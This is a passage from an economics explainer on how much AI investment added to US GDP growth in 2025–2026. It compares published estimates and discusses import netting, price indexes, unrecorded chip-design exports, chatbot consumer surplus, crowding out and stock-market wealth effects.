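| Apollo | Three quarters to Q3 2026 | AI investment, mainly software and computers | Apparently none | 1.3 of about 2 points (65%) |
| Knightley, broad | Year to Q2 2026 | All information processing equipment, software, data centers | None | 50.2% of growth |
| Knightley, strict | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software | None | 44% of growth |
| Knightley, net | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Computers and semiconductors, net of exports | 36% of growth |
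| Rubinton and Patro | 2025, probably the first three quarters | Hardware, software, R&D, data centers | Apparently none | 39% of growth |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | Software, computers, data centers, power | Part of computers and parts, net of exports | 0.73 of 2.1 points (35%) |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | Same | Same | 0.14 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Technology imports | About 20% of growth |
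| Pantheon Macroeconomics | First half of 2025 | AI capital spending | Technology imports | About 0.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs, in Tom's Guide | 2025 | AI investment | Imported equipment | "Basically zero" |
| Goldman Sachs, in Reuters | 2027 (forecast) | AI spending | Imported equipment | 0.2 points |
| Econbrowser | Q3 2026 | Computers, software | Computers and semiconductors, exports not credited | About zero |

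Some of these numbers are not directly comparable because they cover different lengths of time. Slok's 1.3 points accumulated over nine months, which is about 1.7 points at an annual rate. That is well above the gross contribution of 1.18 points that the Fed economists found for the first quarter of 2026. Knightley measures growth over a full year, which evens out the jumps between quarters, so the 36% for the second quarter of 2026 is close to the 37% average for the previous four quarters. The quarterly estimates by Soto and colleagues differ by a factor of five.

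AI's share of growth is misleading for the fourth quarter of 2025, because GDP grew by only 0.2% by BEA's latest figures. The 0.14 percentage points that the Fed economists attribute to AI would be about 70% of that growth. In the following quarter, AI contributed five times as much, but its share was half as large.

### What counts as AI

Software is the most important doubtful case. Soto and colleagues found that software and computers made the largest positive contributions to growth. They subtract only hardware imports, so much of what remains must be software. But software also has the weakest connection with AI. A server full of Nvidia chips is almost certainly for AI, while new software could be an accounting program that a company would have bought anyway. Subtracting imports therefore corrects one mistake but makes the result depend more on the assumption that the growth in software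 spending is due to AI.

Knightley openly assumes that most of the increase in software spending came from AI, and suspects that the estimates are somewhat too high. The assumption may be reasonable for a year in which software investment surged, but it is harder to defend over longer periods, because companies were spending more on software every year long before ChatGPT.

The equipment categories also don't match AI spending exactly. Information processing equipment, which Furman used, includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Knightley's stricter definition leaves them out, along with data center buildings, and reduces the share of growth from 50.2% to 44%. It still includes office computers, which the accounts don't separate from servers.

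The estimates also depend heavily on whether they count research and development. Bove's estimate of 1.52 points for the first quarter of 2026 includes it. Soto and colleagues' estimate of a 1.18-point gross contribution excludes it but includes data centers and power. Some research spending, such as the cost of training models, certainly belongs in the total, but car companies' spending on engine research does not.

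Goldman defines AI investment much more narrowly. It expects US AI investment to reach almost $600 billion in 2026, or nearly 2% of GDP, according to 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026), a Chinese news report on a note by the bank. The official categories, information processing equipment and software, already made up about 4% of GDP in 2025, so economists who use them start with at least twice as much spending as Goldman does.

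Company accounts are an imperfect alternative. They show capital spending by the big technology firms, but Amazon, usually the largest spender, also builds warehouses. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Technology companies also rent more and more data center space from others, and that spending doesn't appear in their capital budgets.

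### Growth since when?

The contribution formula counts all growth in a category, including growth that would have happened without the AI boom. Suppose software makes up 2.5% of GDP and usually grows by 8% a year, adding 0.2 points to GDP growth. During the AI boom, software grows by 12%, adding 0.3 points. Attributing all of that growth to AI gives a contribution of 0.3 points, but only 0.1 points is above the earlier trend.

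S&P Global compared actual spending on data centers, power, information processing equipment, software, and research and development with what it would have been had it followed its 2011 to 2022 trend. It concluded that the boom had made US GDP about half a percent larger by the second quarter of 2025. That is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year since the end of 2022, even though S&P Global's spending categories were among the broadest anyone used.

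Measuring spending against a trend gives a better estimate of AI's contribution, because companies would have kept buying computers and software even if ChatGPT had never appeared. But the result depends on the years that define the trend, and Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates become less reliable with time. An economist who extends a trend from 2022 to 2026 has to guess how much companies would have spent on ordinary technology over those four years, given higher interest rates and new tariffs.

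Another approach is to add up what technology industries produce instead of counting investment. Carpinelli and colleagues did this for the first half of 2025, using value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other firms. This excludes foreign inputs, so there is no need to match imports to investment. They found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of the total.

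This is roughly twice the net share they found by looking at investment, partly because it includes the services that data centers sell as well as the cost of building them. It also includes everything else those industries do. Computer systems design alone contributed more than half of the 0.7 points in the second quarter, and much of that industry's work is ordinary consulting and programming.

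### Matching imports to investment

An economist who subtracts imports from AI investment should subtract only the imports that went into that investment. Suppose an American factory buys foreign chips for $60 and builds them into a server that it sells for $100. Investment rises by $100, imports by $60 and GDP by $40. If the economist subtracts only imports of finished computers and their parts, and the chips are classified as semiconductors, the server seems to add the full $100 to GDP. But subtracting all semiconductor imports would remove too much, because many of those chips go into cars and washing machines.

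Chinn and Knightley subtract semiconductors, while Soto and colleagues do not. The Fed economists also count data centers and power facilities as AI investment without subtracting the foreign transformers and cooling systems inside them. Computing hardware is only half of the AI-related imports that Waugh identified, which suggests that their estimate of AI's net contribution is somewhat too high.

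Exports also matter, because the supply chain crosses the Mexican border in both directions. Waugh found that AI-related exports grew by 35% between 2023 and 2025 and that some of the trade with Mexico probably consists of goods that cross the border several times. Suppose the $80 foreign server in the first example included $15 of parts that a Mexican assembler had bought from Texas. Those parts add $15 to American exports, so the server adds $35 to GDP instead of $20. Soto et al. and Knightley account for this by using net imports. Chinn subtracts imports without adding exports, which makes AI's contribution look smaller.

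The adjustment for trade is not trivial by Knightley's count. Monthly imports of technology goods have tripled in two years to $60 billion, but exports have risen too, from $9 billion to $17 billion.

Finally, all of these figures are in real terms, so the price indexes for investment and imports have to be consistent. Suppose companies spent $100 on foreign servers last year and $120 this year. All of that money goes abroad, so the servers should add nothing to GDP. But if the investment index shows no change in server prices while the import index shows a 20% increase, real investment rises by $20 and real imports don't rise at all. The servers then wrongly appear to add $20 to American output.

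Knightley adjusts imports for inflation with a producer price index for electronic components but takes real investment from the official accounts. Chip prices have surged, and if the components index rose faster than the prices used in the official accounts, Knightley's 36% estimate is too high.

These choices help explain why Knightley and Chinn disagree so much. In an August 2026 Econbrowser post, *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, Chinn found that AI investment and imports had roughly canceled out in recent quarters, except for the second quarter of 2026. Knightley's net share averaged 37% over the four quarters ending with that quarter. Knightley credits exports and uses a different price index for imports, and both choices probably raise the estimate. Soto and colleagues' treatment of exports seems right, because parts made in Texas are American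 output wherever the server is assembled. For semiconductors, it is probably right to subtract some but not all.

### The third quarter of 2026

The latest data show how much spending and output can differ. BEA reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Investment, consumer spending and government spending rose, exports fell, and imports grew by more than in the second quarter. The third-quarter growth estimate was revised up from 3.4%, and Brown writes that part of the revision came from the AI buildout and software investment.

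The same release showed even faster growth, of 5.8%, in final sales to private domestic purchasers, which are consumer spending plus private fixed investment. Economists often treat this measure as a sign of the economy's underlying strength because it leaves out volatile items such as trade and inventories. But leaving out trade means that imports aren't subtracted, so the measure includes the whole $100 of the server and not just the $20. During a boom in imported equipment, it is a better guide to how much Americans are buying than to how much they are producing.

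Gross domestic income grew by 4.4% in the third quarter, which gives some independent support to the 4.3% figure. BEA calculates it by adding up what people and companies earn from production in the United States. In principle it should equal GDP, but calculating it doesn't involve adding foreign servers and then subtracting them.

If Chinn is right that AI investment and imports canceled out, almost all of this growth came from the rest of the economy. Furman's calculation for early 2025 suggested the opposite, that the rest of the economy was not growing. But Chinn's "rest" includes data center buildings and power stations, which he couldn't separate out, as well as spending by households whose AI stocks had gone up. If exports were also credited to AI, its net contribution would probably have been positive, but still far below the gross figure.

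The revision also changes Slok's calculation, which used the earlier data. Growth over the first three quarters of 2026 is now about 2.2% instead of 2%, so 1.3 points would be a little under 60% of it rather than 65%. But BEA also raised its estimate of AI-related investment, so the gross share may have hardly changed. Chinn found that both AI investment and the related imports were larger than BEA had first estimated, so much of the extra investment was equipment made in other countries.

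The gap may widen again in the fourth quarter. Chinn notes that the US goods deficit rose from about $135 billion in September to $149.5 billion in October, and that capital goods were among the imports that increased. The early data don't show how many of those goods were servers.

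## What do the official figures leave out?

Estimates that AI added little to growth after subtracting imports depend on BEA recording AI's output correctly. Several analysts think it misses a good deal, including some at Goldman Sachs, even though the bank's chief economist put AI's contribution in 2025 at "basically zero". In September 2025 the bank's analysts estimated that AI had raised American output by about $160 billion since 2022, Fortune reported, but that official GDP included only $45 billion of this. They started from company revenues and subtracted price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad.

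### Servers and their prices

Goldman's explanation, quoted in Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*, is that BEA treats semiconductors as intermediate inputs, which are goods a firm uses up in making something else. That is right for a chip in a car, but a chip that runs in a data center for years is a capital good, so buying it is investment. Most AI chips enter the country inside finished servers, which BEA does count as investment, though Carpinelli and colleagues suspect that statisticians misclassify some servers too.

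Mistaking equipment for an input distorts GDP most when the equipment is imported. Suppose a company imports AI chips for $1 million. Statisticians should add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. If they count the chips as inputs, they add nothing to investment but still subtract the imports, so GDP comes out $1 million too low.

BEA is unlikely to be missing finished servers on a large scale. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, shows recorded investment in computers and net imports of computers rising almost in step, to around $400 billion a year each. If the investment figures left out many imported servers, imports would have risen well above recorded investment. The investment firm PIMCO also found that the rise in recorded imports of servers and chips since 2023, plus the rise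 in data center construction, roughly matches what the largest AI companies report spending. These checks are imprecise, and tens of billions of dollars could still be missing.

Prices are a separate problem. Statisticians calculate real investment by dividing dollar spending by a price index, so the index matters as much as the spending. In this example, a company spent $100 million on servers last year and $120 million this year:

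| Price index for servers | Real investment this year, at last year's prices | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | $150 million | 50% |
| Unchanged | $120 million | 20% |
| Rises 20% | $100 million | 0% |

The index is also meant to adjust for quality, which is hard to measure for AI servers because their performance changes quickly and companies often buy them under confidential long-term contracts. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, point out that statistical agencies adjust for quality cautiously, and that earlier research found official indexes had understated how fast semiconductor prices were falling.

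Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025 as officially measured, and would have added 0.6 if BEA had measured computer equipment properly. Morningstar does not explain the extra 0.2 points, and the effect on GDP depends heavily on the type of error. Counting servers missing from investment would raise GDP, but better quality adjustment mostly would not, because it would raise real investment and real imports equally when the servers are imported.

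Morningstar has a stronger case against the estimate of zero. It argues that estimates of no contribution omit data center buildings, cooling and power equipment, and spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. These arguments support the 0.4 without any correction to the official data.

In 2026, by contrast, chip prices have surged, and Korinek and McKelvey mention that computing power is getting more expensive. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a paper by BEA economists, had already cited estimates that demand for AI had pushed up chip and server prices substantially. When prices rise, a company can spend 20% more and get no more computing equipment, as the last row of the table shows. Comparing the technology companies' capital budgets for 2025 and 2026 in dollars therefore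 overstates the growth in real investment. BEA's real figures avoid this problem only if its price index captures the price increases.

### What finished data centers produce

Estimates based on investment include the construction of a data center but not most of the services sold from it after it opens. Chatbot subscriptions, exports and computing power for training new models count directly toward GDP. AI that a business buys for its everyday work is usually an intermediate input, which adds nothing to GDP by itself.

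In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI provider earns $25 and the software company $75. If the company could have written the same program without the tool, GDP would have risen by $100 anyway. AI raises GDP here only if the company writes more or better software with it, and that gain appears in the software company's income. So part of what AI contributes may already be in GDP, but nobody can separate it from the rest.

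The production-side estimate by Carpinelli and colleagues includes sales of AI services. But data processing and related information services, which include cloud hosting, contributed only 0.14 of the 0.7 points in the second quarter of 2025. The estimate suggests that investment figures understate technology's part in growth. It gives no reason to think that growth itself was higher than reported, because BEA had already counted all of this output.

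The same economists say sales could soon matter much more. In October 2025, cloud companies were charging between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent out a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, which cost about $4.5 million to deploy and $190,000 a year to run. At those prices, a rack pays for itself in roughly five to eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate about a year, with a considerable margin of error because some costs and discounts are hard to measure. They conclude that new data centers could bring in about as much revenue each year as companies spend on building them, and that this could raise GDP substantially within months.

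The calculation assumes that customers rent the racks nearly all the time and that rental prices don't fall. If a company rents out its rack 70% of the time at 40% below the lowest of those prices, the payback period is about 21 months. The assumption about prices has been fairly accurate so far, since computing power has become more expensive in 2026. But long-term customers get discounts, and today's chips will rent for less once better ones are plentiful.

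A bigger difficulty is the assumption that final users buy a large share of the services. Carpinelli and colleagues defend it by arguing that few ordinary businesses had adopted AI yet. The assumption becomes less accurate as more companies use AI at work, because their purchases are mostly intermediate inputs. Cloud revenue also overlaps with other AI revenue. If an AI company rents a rack for $7 million to serve subscribers who pay it $10 million, final sales are $10 million, not $17 million.

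The AI revenue that analysts could see in 2025 was well below the spending. Morningstar estimates that AI services brought in perhaps $100 billion from end users, while the large technology companies' capital spending was $245 billion in 2024. The gap doesn't refute the payback calculation, because that spending also covers other countries and ordinary cloud computing, and many of the servers train models instead of serving customers. Exports of computer services were running at $82 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025, up 11%, or about $8 billion, which is 0.03% of GDP.

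### How much more AI for the money?

Korinek and McKelvey try to measure everything that AI systems produce, whoever uses it. They imagine all data centers and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and labor and sells AI services to everyone else. The island's GDP is the value of those services and of newly trained models, minus the imports. They estimate this GDP from the electricity that data centers use and the rental prices of chips, so free chatbots count too. Their estimate is $102 billion for 2024 and $251 billion for 2025, the latter about 0.8% of US GDP.

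They then adjust for quality. The price of AI at a given level of performance on standard tests has been falling by about 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. With this adjustment, the island's real GDP grew by 2,658% in 2025. If the whole improvement had passed into final goods and services, it would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025.

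Korinek and McKelvey present these as upper bounds, and the true effect was probably far smaller. Someone who uses a chatbot to correct the grammar in an email gains little when the model gets much better at mathematics. The result also depends heavily on which year's prices are used. AI made up about 0.35% of GDP in 2024, and multiplying that share by growth of 2,658% gives about 9 percentage points. At 2025 prices, when AI was much cheaper, the same increase is worth less than 1 point. An average of two such different numbers is a poor measure of how much better off the economy was.

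Korinek and McKelvey worry about a future in which AI can replace human labor instead of assisting it, because the value of AI's output would then no longer depend on how much people can do with it. They do not claim that mismeasured AI has materially distorted headline GDP so far. Korinek also works at the research institute of the AI company Anthropic.

### Chips designed in America and sold abroad

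Epoch AI has found a more concrete omission, the income Nvidia earns abroad from its chip designs. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them, and sells them abroad to server manufacturers, who ship finished servers to American data centers. Suppose Nvidia pays $10,000 for a chip and sells it for $40,000, and the server maker charges an American company $50,000. The American company's investment adds $50,000 to GDP, and the import subtracts $50,000. But Nvidia earned $30,000 of that price for its design, so statisticians should also record a $30,000 export. They don't, because the chip never left the United States and nobody paid separately for the design.

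BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that customs documents do not cover such sales. International guidelines have for years called for counting these sales as exports, and a 2025 revision made this more explicit, but BEA has not done so. It lacks the data, and critics objected that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote domestic manufacturing. Taiwan's statisticians do follow the guidelines, so Nvidia's margin is missing from Taiwanese GDP as well.

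Epoch AI uses Nvidia's US operating profit as a stand-in for the missing exports and calculates that official figures understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. That is large compared with Federal Reserve economists' net estimates of AI's contribution, which average a little over 0.4 points for the two quarters around the turn of 2026. The true understatement could be smaller, because Nvidia may import some chips at cost, or larger, because profit leaves out some of the company's American expenses. BEA already counts the cost of designing chips as investment, but adding the income isn't double counting, just as GDP includes both a new furniture factory and the furniture it makes.

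Gross domestic income is a partial check because it includes Nvidia's profits. If GDP misses 0.3 points of growth, income should grow faster than GDP, other things being equal. In BEA's second estimate for the third quarter of 2026, income grew only 0.1 points faster. One quarter is weak evidence, especially since errors in the two measures are large enough that income was 0.9% below GDP at the start of the year. The accounting argument is still convincing, and Carpinelli and colleagues had raised a similar possibility. Epoch AI's further calculation, that the gap could approach 2 points by the end of 2028, is much weaker because it assumes that Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially.

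### Data as an asset

Companies also spend money collecting and organizing data for their own use. BEA treats this spending as a running cost, but the 2025 edition of the international accounting standards recommends treating it as investment. US statisticians made the same change for software in 1999 and for research and development in 2013, as Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) note.

*The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) estimates how growth figures would change if data were counted as investment. It values data at the cost of planning, recording, organizing and storing it, excluding the cost of analyzing it. Average growth between 2002 and 2024 rises from 2.20% to 2.28% a year. Information technology's contribution to growth rises by a third, from 0.38 to 0.51 percentage points, partly because some growth previously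 attributed to productivity is now attributed to having more data.

Little of this has to do with the AI boom. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, and the estimates cover all kinds of business data, including insurance records and databases that help managers make decisions. They also exclude data used in research and development, which probably includes much of the data that AI companies use to train their models. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that valuing data at cost is also a problem because better AI can make old records much more valuable without changing what they cost to collect. The official figures also leave out most spending on reorganizing businesses around AI, though that matters mainly for measuring productivity.

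### What free chatbots are worth

Most people who use chatbots don't pay for them. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users. Household consumption in the national accounts includes the subscriptions but not the free use.

Economists measure this kind of benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and its price. A person who would pay up to $50 a month for a $20 chatbot subscription has a surplus of $30. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is the full $50.

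Because free products have no price, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, estimated their value by asking people how much money they would want in return for losing access to various digital goods. Brynjolfsson and Collis later applied the method to generative AI and found that regular users wanted $98 on average to go without it for a month. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) multiplies this by 82 million users and 12 months to get $97 billion for 2024, or about 0.33% of GDP. AI companies' recorded US revenue from these tools was only about $7 billion, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

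The latest version, *What is Generative AI Worth?* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026), compares surveys from July 2025 and March 2026. The average value per user rose from $98 to $124.50 a month and the number of users from 98 million to 115 million, so the total value rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year.

But the median user wanted only $11.40 in 2026. If everyone valued AI at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. Most of the surplus therefore comes from a small number of people who gave very high figures. Some of them may really depend on AI, and a correct total should include them. But a few careless or exaggerated answers can also change the result a lot.

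Answers are also less reliable when nothing is at stake. Brynjolfsson (2025) explains that participants in the Facebook experiments risked actually losing access, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Asking people how much they would need to be paid to give something up also generally produces higher values than asking how much they would pay to get it.

There is also some risk of double counting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use AI at work value it more. If AI helps them earn more or produce more for their employer, GDP already includes part of that benefit.

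GDP also leaves out benefits from earlier technologies. Collis reports that the gains from Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to a broader measure of US growth between 2004 and 2017, and that improvements in smartphones would have added 0.63 points. If the surplus from chatbots is added to growth today, these gains must be added to growth in earlier years for a comparison to show whether AI has made a difference.

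### Growth or welfare?

Nvidia's unrecorded exports, misclassified servers and unmeasured improvements in AI services sold to final users all affect GDP growth, because they are output that GDP is meant to include. Treating data as an asset would also raise measured growth, but by changing what counts as investment. The surplus from chatbots affects welfare but not GDP, which values products at the price people pay and would leave the surplus out even with perfect data.

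Welfare and GDP can move in opposite directions. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a chatbot that assesses patients accurately. If people then need fewer paid appointments, they are better off, but recorded output may fall.

The three corrections to GDP can't be added together. Goldman's $160 billion comes from company revenues, so the part that official figures miss probably includes some of the Nvidia income that Epoch AI found. Morningstar's extra 0.2 points may overlap with both. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 points is the best documented.

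Correcting for it would also raise total growth. Adding 0.3 points would bring AI's contribution to 1.03 points of 2.4% growth in the first quarter of 2026, and its share would rise from the Federal Reserve economists' 35% to 43%. The rest of the economy's contribution would remain just under 1.4 points.

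## What would growth have been without the AI boom?

People who talk about the economy "without AI" may have any of four situations in mind:

- The boom never happened. Companies never started building data centers on today's scale, and the workers and money went elsewhere from the beginning.
- AI spending stops rising but stays high. Companies spend as much next year as they did this year.
- AI spending collapses. Investors lose confidence, share prices fall and companies cancel their plans.
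- New AI models arrive more slowly, perhaps because a law requires more testing, while people go on using the existing ones.

Evidence about how the economy would have grown without the AI boom doesn't show what would happen if the boom collapsed, but Sacks treats it as proof that stopping AI would halt the economy. People use his argument against policies that would only slow the development of new models.

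### If the boom had never happened

Without the boom, other businesses and home builders would have faced less competition for almost everything that data centers use.

Without the AI boom, interest rates would probably have been lower. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) explains that when companies want to invest more, they push up the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The Federal Reserve then has to keep its own rate higher than it otherwise would. Furman notes that the boom began when the Fed already considered the economy to be at full employment and inflation was above its target. The Fed therefore had good reason to offset much of the extra demand. Without AI, it could have cut rates sooner or raised them less. Housing would have gained the most, since home building is the part of investment that James Hamilton expects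 any tightening to hurt most, according to Econbrowser.

Electricity and chips would have been cheaper too. Neil Dutta, head of economic research at Renaissance Macro, said in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, 2025) that rising utility bills are leaving households with less to spend on other things in parts of the Midwest and Southeast, where there is spare land for giant data centers. His firm's estimate that AI had added more to growth than consumers had helped start the discussion, but he was not convinced that AI spending was a net gain for the economy. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. Four Federal Reserve economists found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues,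 2026) that such price increases were large enough to raise headline inflation, which gives the Fed one more reason to keep interest rates up.

Data centers also draw construction workers away from other projects. Employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, told Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, that they couldn't hire anyone to install heating and air conditioning because all the workers were on data center jobs. Some of those workers would otherwise have been fitting out homes, shops and schools.

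All of this would have made growth without AI stronger than simple subtraction suggests. The main effect in the other direction is that share prices would have been lower without the boom, so households that own shares would have spent less.

Furman weighed these effects when he guessed that other growth might have replaced about half of what AI added. In an autumn 2025 interview, Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, he said that without the data centers, the United States would have imported fewer chips, and lower interest rates would have led to more real estate investment. But consumers were spending more because of the strong stock market, and that spending would have been lost. On balance, he thought roughly half of GDP growth was coming from the data center boom, rather than the 92% in his accounting exercise.

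Furman's estimate is a judgment, made without a model, and it combines two adjustments. The first, for buying fewer foreign chips, only corrects for output that was never produced in the US. The second, for extra real estate investment, covers activity that would have replaced AI investment. Furman did not say how much of the half came from the second.

### How much other spending did AI displace?

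When AI spending displaces other spending, economists call it crowding out. Jessica Rindels and David Mericle of Goldman Sachs tried to measure this effect in August 2026, and Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* summarizes their results. They estimated US AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or about 2% of GDP.

Rindels and Mericle found that AI displaces other spending in three ways. Companies that buy AI services, and the technology giants, cut back on other software and equipment. Builders move to data centers, where gross margins are more than twice as high as on projects outside technology. Heavy borrowing by AI companies raises interest rates for other borrowers, though so far by only 0.05 percentage points, which may have reduced other investment by $10 billion. They concluded that people exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and the amount of activity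 it crowds out.

The $10 billion is tiny, about 0.03% of GDP, but it covers only borrowing costs, not the builders or the software budgets. Shifts within technology budgets also matter more for the counterfactual than they seem to. Suppose a company cancels $1 million of ordinary software to pay for $1 million of AI software. GDP doesn't change, which is why Rindels and Mericle consider such displacement unimportant for the economy as a whole. But an economist who adds up AI spending will credit AI with $1 million of output, even though the company would otherwise have spent the same amount on ordinary software.

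Baker, an economist who has long warned about bubbles, thinks that AI is pulling substantial real resources away from other investment, and that this probably matters more now than interest rates. His evidence includes widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers. Investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025, home building has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, and real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years.

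Spending on nonresidential buildings other than data centers and power facilities fell 13% over the past year after adjusting for construction costs, according to Furman's figures. Spending on factories fell 22%, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell 13%.

These declines would look much the same if AI had nothing to do with them. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute lists other causes in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, his notes for a briefing in early 2026, including uncertainty about tariffs, deportations, doubts about the Fed's independence and upward pressure on interest rates from the 2025 tax law. Baker himself mentions that deportations have worsened the shortage of construction workers. Mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point over the past year, but mostly in the last two months, and home building has been falling for much longer.

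A decline in other investment at the end of 2025 also fits weak demand better than a shortage of builders. Investment in equipment other than computers and communications gear fell by 17% in the fourth quarter, according to Pantheon Macroeconomics, which called the decline "worryingly broad-based" (Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). Competition from data centers wouldn't explain lower investment in equipment they don't use, such as tractors. If companies bought fewer machines because tariffs made them nervous, they would have done so without AI as well, and nothing would have replaced the AI spending.

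Economists also disagree about how much AI spending has raised interest rates. Baker reports a widely held view that it explains most of the rise of about 1 percentage point in the ten-year Treasury rate over the past year, but he has doubts. Investors may simply expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher for a while. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Hatzius of Goldman attributed a similar rise across developed economies partly to government deficits and partly to "AI-linked borrowing". He estimated that the rise would reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6% if it lasted. If AI is responsible for even a quarter of that, it would reduce GDP by about 0.15%, several times the $10 billion of displacement estimated in the August study. Much of the rise in rates came after that study, so its estimate may already be too low.

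Total private investment has stayed close to its trend since 2010 and has been a roughly constant share of GDP since 2018, according to Alisdair McKay, an adviser at the Minneapolis Fed, in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich 2026). Housing has shrunk as a share of GDP, and nonresidential construction has too, to a lesser extent. McKay finds the lack of growth in total investment relative to GDP surprising, because a great new investment opportunity should make a country invest more, and "we have not done that in the aggregate".

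The data would look like this if AI had crowded out other investment dollar for dollar, or if interest rates that were high for reasons unrelated to AI had held back housing during the AI boom. Horwich mentions both explanations, since the Fed's fight against inflation had already made mortgages expensive.

Even if AI investment has displaced other investment dollar for dollar, it still affects GDP, because houses are mostly produced in the US and servers are mostly imported. If a country builds $100 less housing and installs $100 more servers, $80 of which are imported, total investment stays the same but domestic output falls by up to $80.

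Furman's figures allow a rough check on how much other investment AI could have displaced. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell by 0.7 points, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1%. Spending on data centers and their equipment has risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. If AI had caused the whole drop, it would have displaced other investment equal to about half of this extra spending, the same proportion that Furman guessed in 2025. But he estimates that only about 0.3% of GDP from the extra spending went to American producers, while most of the lost investment was probably domestic. AI would then have displaced more American output than it added, which is hard to believe because data centers employ so few builders compared with the rest of construction. AI probably caused some of the drop, and tariffs and high interest rates the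 rest.

### Share prices and household spending

Economists usually estimate the wealth effect in two steps. They work out how much richer households have become because share prices have risen, and multiply that by the amount households tend to spend out of each extra dollar:

extra spending = gain in share wealth × spending per extra dollar

Based on past data, households usually spend 2 or 3 cents of each dollar their shares gain. If AI shares gain $4 trillion and households spend 2.5 cents of each dollar, consumption rises by $100 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP.

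Pantheon used this method for late 2025. It estimated that households' holdings of the seven largest technology stocks had gained $3.8 trillion over the year. Based on past behavior, it estimated that this gain raised consumption by 0.4% in the fourth quarter, or a little over 2 cents of spending per dollar gained, and added 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth (Edwards 2026, *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*). Goldman also estimated that the AI wealth effect had added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth in the year to October 2026, equivalent to 0.25% of GDP.

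Other estimates look much larger, mainly because they cover more shares or more years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Spending per extra dollar | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon | Seven technology stocks, 2025 | A little over 2 cents (implied) | 0.3 points of GDP growth |
| Goldman Sachs | AI stocks, year to October 2026 | – | 0.25% of GDP |
| Bigot and Espic, Banque de France | All shares, 2025 | 2.7 cents | About half of 2% consumption growth |
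| McKay, Minneapolis Fed | Shares since November 2022 | 3 cents | Consumption higher by 0.5% to 1% of GDP |
| Gangnes, University of Hawaiʻi | AI-related stock gains since late 2022 | – | $255 billion to $509 billion of consumption |

McKay's figure is a rise in the level of consumption over almost four years, so it should not be subtracted from one year's growth. The French estimate, cited in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), covers a single year. Half of 2% is 1 point of consumption growth, or about 0.7 points of GDP growth. Furman calculates that seven AI companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Two fifths of 0.7 is just under 0.3, close to what Pantheon and Goldman found.

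Wages grew too slowly to account for the growth in consumer spending. Baker says total wages rose by only 0.6% over the past year after inflation, while Econbrowser puts consumption growth at 2.5%. People were partly drawing on their savings, and Baker thinks richer households were spending their stock gains. The wealthiest 10% of households own almost 90% of the shares that Americans hold, so a small share of households can account for much of the increase.

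These estimates probably overstate what households would have lost without AI. Furman's seven companies more than tripled in value, but the rest of the market also rose by about half, and Microsoft and Amazon would presumably have gained something from ordinary growth in cloud computing. The Fed would also have cut interest rates in response to weaker consumer spending, so other spending could have replaced some of the lost consumption, just as it could have replaced data center investment.

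### Estimates of growth without the boom

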